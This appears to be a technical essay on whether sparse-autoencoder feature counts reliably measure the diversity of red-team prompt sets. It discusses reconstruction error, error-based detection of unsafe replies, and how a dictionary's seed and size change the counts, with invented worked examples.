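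If training an SAE on narrow text helps with medicine and refusals, the obvious fix is to train one on red-team prompts. The closest test is an SAE for Qwen trained on general chat text, which recovered a concept that matters for safety. But the report studied only one direction in a model with half a billion parameters, and it didn't measure whether feature counts became better at detecting varied attacks.

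The repair might not need much data. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovers much of the reconstruction quality of one trained on 500 million. At 200 tokens per prompt, 5 million tokens is 25,000 prompts, which automated red-teaming can easily produce. But according to the same paper, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features, so a small training set may be enough to lower the error but not to give a dependable count.

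The training text can also be too narrow. In the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a reader asked about training only on examples of refusal. The reply, explicitly a guess, was that the SAE might use its spare capacity to learn niche combinations of a few concepts. If so, a tester would see a high feature count for prompts that differ only in small details.

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) argues that training a dictionary on text foreign to the model can produce "fake features", which reflect quirks of the dataset rather than anything the model represents. It proposes training on text the model generated, but such text would seldom include the ciphers and garbled suffixes that red-teamers use. Training on a mixture of ordinary chat and attacks from many sources seems a sensible compromise, but it is untested for this purpose and would leave out attacks that nobody has invented yet.

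### Reporting the error beside the count

A cheaper repair keeps the existing dictionary and reports how badly it reconstructs each prompt. If xₜ is the activation at token t, eₜ is its error and x̄ is the average activation in a reference collection, the unexplained share is

u = Σₜ ‖eₜ‖² / Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̄‖²

A high value indicates that the prompt's features describe it poorly. In the example above, it would distinguish C from A, even though they have the same features. But an average over tokens can hide a short unusual phrase. If a prompt has 20 tokens with equal variance, and 19 leave 10 per cent unexplained while one leaves 70 per cent, the prompt's share is only 13 per cent. Also reporting the highest share for any single token would reveal the phrase.

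The closest thing to a test is the "energy score" that Suresh and colleagues use to measure how unfamiliar a text is to the model:

energy = ‖e‖²/s + Σ zᵢ ln[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

where s is the median squared error on the SAE's training text and pᵢ is how often feature i is active there. The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor, and the second when rare features are strongly active. A feature that is active on half of the training examples has a weight of 0, while one that is active on one in a thousand has a weight of 6.9.

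In the small GPT-2 model, putting typos in half the words raised the average energy from 527.9 to 568.7. Fine-tuning on misspelled texts with high energy also gave a final loss over 3 per cent lower than fine-tuning on those with the lowest energy. These results give the combined score some support as a measure of unfamiliarity, but nobody appears to have tested whether reporting error beside a feature count improves comparisons between red-team sets. For that purpose it would be better to keep the two terms separate, because a high total could come from rare features, which the count already includes, or from error, which the count ignores.

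### Flagging prompts with unusually high error

A tester could also set aside every prompt whose error is above some limit, then read those prompts or test them more thoroughly. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested a similar idea on models' replies. They grouped safe replies into clusters, adapted the SAE slightly to each cluster, and scored each new reply by the adapted SAE's reconstruction error at the last token. Training uses no unsafe examples.

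The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unsafe reply scores higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The error-based method averaged 0.909 over five models with at least 8 billion parameters, so reconstruction error clearly contains a signal. But the SAE was hardly necessary, because a Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical model fitted to the activations without an SAE, averaged 0.903. With a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of safe replies, the error-based method caught between 45 and 72 per cent of unsafe ones, depending on the model.

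Unfamiliar harmless text is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of it and tested a related method, which scores distance between features instead of reconstruction error. Its AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models, and was worse than chance on three of them. They then adjusted the scores in each cluster using labelled samples of 1 per cent of the unsafe data and 1 per cent of the new harmless data. After that, the error-based method reached an AUROC of at least 0.976 on every model. They give no figure for this method before the adjustment, but it probably had some of the same trouble, since an SAE can reconstruct any unfamiliar text badly.

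High reconstruction error is a reason for a red-teamer to look at a prompt, but it is not evidence that the prompt is harmful or new. The bread question F, for example, would have a high error in a dictionary trained only on conversations about crime. Every dictionary also reconstructs some ordinary passages poorly, so a red-teamer should set the threshold for high error using harmless prompts of similar length, language and format.

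*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) edits SAE features in a system that finds defects in images. It keeps the reconstruction error because new defects may not resemble the examples the dictionary learned from, and it reports that the error contains information the detector needs. New jailbreaks may also differ from the dictionary's training examples, so their reconstruction error may be informative too.

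### Clustering the errors

Errors of the same size can come from different missing features. Suppose C leaves the error (0, 0, 2) and a prompt written in a cipher leaves (0, 0, −2). A limit on size would treat these errors alike because they have the same length, but they point in opposite directions. Grouping prompts by the direction of their errors would separate the two, and a tester could then report the number of error clusters alongside the number of features.

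This seems to be only a proposal so far. Chen and colleagues use a different procedure, clustering the features and then measuring the error. Engels and colleagues came closer by training new SAEs on the error. They found some interpretable features, but the new SAEs left more than half of the error's variance unexplained, and the work did not involve red-team prompts.

Clustering the reconstruction errors would also have the same difficulties as clustering activations, such as choosing the number of clusters and combining many tokens into one vector. Because about half of the error is a linear function of the activation, the resulting clusters might be largely the same as those from clustering activations. Removing the linear part first would reduce this overlap, but would also remove the part most likely to contain absent features.

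A tester could check the idea by deleting the feature for German from a trained dictionary, which creates a known gap. German prompts should then produce reconstruction errors that resemble one another. The tester could see whether these errors form a separate cluster or can't be distinguished from the errors that every prompt produces.

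## How the count changes with the dictionary's seed and size

Training an SAE with a new seed changes only its starting weights, but this is enough to change many of the features it learns from the same target model and training text. A larger dictionary also tends to divide concepts more finely. Either change can alter a prompt set's feature count, even if the prompts and the target model stay the same.

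### Matching features across seeds

The features of a dictionary have no natural order, so feature 500 in one dictionary is normally unrelated to feature 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once using the features' encoder directions and once using their decoder directions. They call a feature shared if it has the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

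Two Top-K dictionaries of 32,768 features, trained with different seeds on one MLP of Pythia-160M using the same text in the same order, shared 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,072 features shared 30 per cent. The proportion of unmatched features fell slowly as more seeds were added for Pythia. With nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

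Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-K dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of them, though most features recurred either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. This average is much higher than 42 per cent, but the two figures come from different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and ignoring the encoder makes the test more lenient.

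A convincing label is weak evidence that a feature will recur in a dictionary trained with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose found an unmatched feature that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it activates. Gerasimov and colleagues also got high label scores from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, where few features recurred.

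Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. A tester who compared several of these SAEs would probably underestimate how much the seed matters.

### Disagreement over which dictionaries are stable

Gerasimov and colleagues compared types of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer. In the table, a feature is unstable if it recurs in at most 5 per cent of the other dictionaries, and stable if it recurs in at least 95 per cent.

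| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Hierarchical Top-K (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| Top-K | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Top-K | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |

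ReLU dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty are the most reproducible, but they reconstruct activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between dictionaries trained with the penalty than between Top-K dictionaries.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that Top-K dictionaries can be highly consistent. For Top-K dictionaries trained on a language model, they report an average absolute cosine of about 0.80 over the best one-to-one pairing. This does not necessarily contradict the other figures, because an average of 0.80 does not determine how many pairs pass a limit of 0.7. All of them would pass if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, but only half would pass if half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half had 0.6.

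Their theoretical argument is harder to apply to real models. It shows that two Top-K dictionaries must be the same, apart from order and scale, if they reconstruct the data perfectly, if different sparse codes never produce the same activation, and if the data contains a suitable set of

k × C(d, k)²

codes, where d is the number of features. For a dictionary of FAC's size, with d = 65,536 and k = 20, this is about 10¹⁵⁷ codes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real dictionaries could still agree, but the theorem gives no assurance that they will. In a simulation with 16 true features, a Top-K SAE recovered them with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. The simulated SAE had the correct number of features and the correct k, which nobody knows for a language model.

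The evidence on dictionary size is also mixed. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as dictionaries grew. Gerasimov and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and layer. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the stable share in seven of them, but the unstable share rose in five and fell in four. It rose from 6.2 to 46.8 per cent in one layer of Pythia and fell from 21.9 to 8.8 per cent in an early layer of GPT-2.

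Training on more text makes features more stable, up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setup, the unstable share fell during training and levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared small training runs on Gemma 2 2B with a run on 500 million tokens. By a test like Paulo and Belrose's, 2.2 per cent of Top-K-type features matched after 5 million tokens, and 28.9 per cent after 50 million. For penalised ReLU dictionaries, the figures were 28.4 and 47.3 per cent.

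Those runs may have shared a seed. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper gives as examples, both features have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different random weights. Dictionaries with different seeds might therefore match even less. A tester who trains a small dictionary on red-team text has reason to check its features against a second run before relying on them.

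### What unstable features do to a count

Unstable features matter less to the SAE's reconstruction than stable ones do. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. This still degraded the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less than switching off the stable ones did.

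Unstable features were each active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, so they made up about 3 of the 64 features active on a typical token. A binary count gives them more weight. They were about 10 per cent of the dictionary, and their share of the count for a large prompt set could approach that figure.

Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones. Typical unstable features responded to words beginning with "Tro" or "Div". A prompt set with a varied vocabulary would activate more of these features, so part of the feature count may measure variety of wording, which distinct-n measures with far less computation.

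However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds span much the same low-dimensional regions of activation space, so they are not simply noise. Each SAE seems to divide the same region in its own way. For example, suppose the region is a plane, and one dictionary has three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs have a cosine of only 0.5, so no features match, yet both dictionaries can rebuild any activation in the plane.

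The count for a single prompt can then depend on the seed. An activation at 0° needs one feature in the first dictionary but two in the second (those at 60° and 300°). An activation at 60° needs two in the first and one in the second. Which prompt activates more features therefore depends on the dictionary. For a set that contains both prompts, the count is 2 with either dictionary. Such differences may partly cancel out in larger sets, but this isn't guaranteed.

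### Splitting

Splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that features are not the unique, complete and indivisible units that some researchers hope for. Gerasimov and colleagues summarise the work as showing that features vary with dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose add that a second SAE trained on the first one's features can break those features into more specific ones.

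In the invented dictionary, adding the bank email E to the lock question A adds two features, email format and impersonation, while adding the bread question F adds only baking. If a larger dictionary split baking into bread, yeast and cooking methods, and F activated all three, F would add three features instead of one.

| | One baking feature | Three baking features |
|---|---|---|
| Features that E adds to A | 2 | 2 |
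| Features that F adds to A | 1 | 3 |
| Total for A and E | 7 | 7 |
| Total for A and F | 6 | 8 |

With the larger dictionary, the set with a harmless question has a higher count than the set with a new kind of attack. Dividing both counts by the dictionary's size would not change their order.

A relevance filter would remove all three baking features but keep the parts of a harmful feature that had split. On the filtered list used earlier, A and the burglar story D together activate two relevant features (break-in intent and harmful request), while A and E activate three. If a larger dictionary has one break-in feature for direct requests and another for stories, A and D also activate three, and the two pairs tie. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the target handles the story differently from the direct request.

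### Absorption and redundancy

Absorption occurs when a general feature doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature covers them instead. Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A Is for Absorption*. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a dictionary with one feature for words starting with L and another for "lion", where the general feature may fail to activate on "lion".

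The sparsity penalty can cause this, because it favours one active feature over two that rebuild the same activation. Suppose the target model represents a text about algebra as a general mathematics component plus a component specific to algebra. Training then favours a single algebra feature that combines the two, and the general mathematics feature does not activate on algebra. In a Top-K dictionary, the combined feature leaves room for another feature among the k active ones.

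For red-teaming, the worry is that more specific features could absorb a general feature for harmful requests. If the features for break-in intent and impersonation did this, none of the invented prompts would activate the general feature. Coverage of the four relevant features would fall from 3/4 to 2/4, although the prompts would be just as harmful. A and E, which share only the general feature, would have no features in common.

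Redundant features can raise the count, because a prompt can activate two features that respond to nearly the same pattern, and both are counted. *Beyond Sparsity* (Pan, Wang and Lei) reports that SAEs often learn significantly redundant features, and proposes a form of dropout, which randomly removes parts of the signal during training. *C²R* penalises an SAE when features with similar directions are active together, and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. Neither result shows that the feature count becomes more stable.

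### Features that miss similar texts

A feature can also fail to activate, for no obvious reason, on texts similar to those that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 texts that activated a feature and had a language model write 10 similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

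Among dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. In a second collection of smaller dictionaries, average sensitivity also fell as dictionary size increased, for all seven types of SAE. Features with good labels could still have low sensitivity. In one of the largest dictionaries, 82 of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

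Poorly written test texts don't seem to be why features failed to activate. Human annotators, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that did activate it. The averages may still be too favourable for red-teaming, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79 per cent of the features in the million-feature dictionaries.

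Low sensitivity gives credit for paraphrases. If a feature has sensitivity s, and its activations on similar prompts are independent, the chance that at least one of n such prompts activates it is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 0.5, one prompt has a 50 per cent chance of activating a given feature, and five paraphrases have a 97 per cent chance of activating it at least once. Five versions of A would activate nearly twice as many of these features as A alone, although they make the same request. With s = 0.86, the chance rises only from 86 to nearly 100 per cent, so this inflation of the count comes mainly from the minority of insensitive features.

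### Same features, same count or same ranking

How much the dictionary's seed and size matter depends on the tester's claim. Claiming that a prompt set never activates the feature for impersonation requires feature stability (another dictionary would contain the same feature). Claiming that the set covers 80 per cent of a list requires count stability (another dictionary would give about the same figure). Claiming that one prompt set is more diverse than another requires only ranking stability (another dictionary would put the sets in the same order).

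The ranking of prompt sets can change even when most features stay the same. In the baking example, 11 of the 12 original features are unchanged, but the ranking of the two sets reverses. The ranking can also stay the same when no features match. This would happen if a new dictionary replaced every feature with three narrower ones that were always active together, because every count would triple. The published figures of 30 and 42 per cent shared features therefore don't show how often the ranking would change.

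*PhysSAE* (2026) offers a loose parallel from neural networks trained to solve physics equations. Matched features from SAEs trained with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. A summary measure of where causal effects were concentrated was stable, but across seeds of the networks rather than seeds of the SAE.

*Less is Enough* tested FAC's method with dictionaries of 16,384 to 131,072 features, and the AUPRC of the resulting toxicity classifiers ranged from 59.74 to 62.67. This range is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.41 between training runs in the main experiment, so dictionary size made no clear difference to the classifiers. The ablation measured downstream performance, however, and dictionaries of different sizes could still rank two existing prompt sets differently. It also did not test different seeds.

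### A test of rankings

A direct test would train dictionaries with at least five seeds at each of three sizes, keeping the target model, layer, training text and number of active features per token fixed. The tester would then count the active features in each of about 20 prompt sets with equal numbers of prompts and tokens. Some pairs of sets should include one that is known to be more diverse, such as a varied set and a copy in which paraphrases replace half the prompts. The activation threshold also affects the count, so the tester should choose it beforehand by the same rule for every dictionary.

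The invented results below, for three prompt sets and four dictionaries, show what to report.

| Dictionary | Set P | Set Q | Set R | P minus Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 features, seed 1 | 410 | 380 | 300 | +30 |
| 16,384 features, seed 2 | 395 | 400 | 310 | −5 |
| 65,536 features, seed 1 | 900 | 960 | 700 | −60 |
| 65,536 features, seed 2 | 880 | 930 | 690 | −50 |

R ranks last in all four dictionaries, even though its count more than doubles as the dictionary gets larger. P and Q change order in 3 of the 6 comparisons between dictionaries. Across all three pairs of prompt sets, there are 3 reversals in 18 comparisons, or 17 per cent.

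When comparing two prompt sets, the spread across seeds in the difference between their counts matters more than the spread in each count, because a dictionary that raises one count often raises the other. If the difference is normally distributed across seeds with a mean of 100 features and a standard deviation of 100, about 16 per cent of dictionaries would reverse the order of the two sets. Two dictionaries chosen at random would give different orders about 27 per cent of the time.

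Some reversals in the order of two sets would be harmless because the sets are almost equally diverse. The tester could check this by redrawing each set's prompts from its original source and counting again with a single dictionary. If redrawing the prompts reverses the order as often as changing the dictionary does, the main problem is that the sets are too similar or too small to rank.

The seed experiments by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues don't answer this question, because they compare features rather than prompt sets. Their measures are also becoming standard. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of features with any close match, and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song,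 Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. A dictionary for measuring prompt diversity would also need a reversal rate.

### Merging dictionaries or averaging over them

One possible fix is to build a single dictionary from features that recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several seeds, dropped any with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief additional training on about 2 million tokens, the merged dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its average label score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but its scores on two tests of targeted edits to the model fell slightly. Some features became less reproducible during the additional training, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

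A merged dictionary should give steadier counts because it contains fewer seed-dependent features. But the features that recur least are also active less often on average, so merging could easily drop a feature for an unusual attack, which a red-teamer may care about more than any common feature. Merging also does not undo feature splitting. If the features for bread, yeast and cooking methods each have a cosine of 0.6 with a general baking feature, the pool keeps all four, and F could activate them all.

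Averaging is simpler because the tester counts features separately in each dictionary and doesn't have to match them across dictionaries. A rare feature that appears with only one seed still adds a little to the average. In the example with an average difference of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, averaging over four independent seeds halves the standard deviation and reduces the chance of a reversed order from 16 to about 2 per cent.

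Averaging counts across dictionary sizes needs more care, because larger dictionaries usually give larger counts. Suppose set P has 1,000 features to set Q's 900 in a small dictionary, but 6,000 to Q's 6,300 in a large one. Q has the higher raw average, at 3,600 against 3,500. P is ahead on the average percentage difference, because it is 11 per cent ahead in the small dictionary and only 5 per cent behind in the large one. Neither average settles which set is more diverse, so the tester should report that the ranking changes with dictionary size.

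Training several dictionaries takes more compute, although the tester can reuse the target's activations. Averaging also can't correct an error that every dictionary shares. If long prompts or unusual spelling inflate the count with every dictionary, the average will be steadier but no closer to the number of different ways the prompts test the target.
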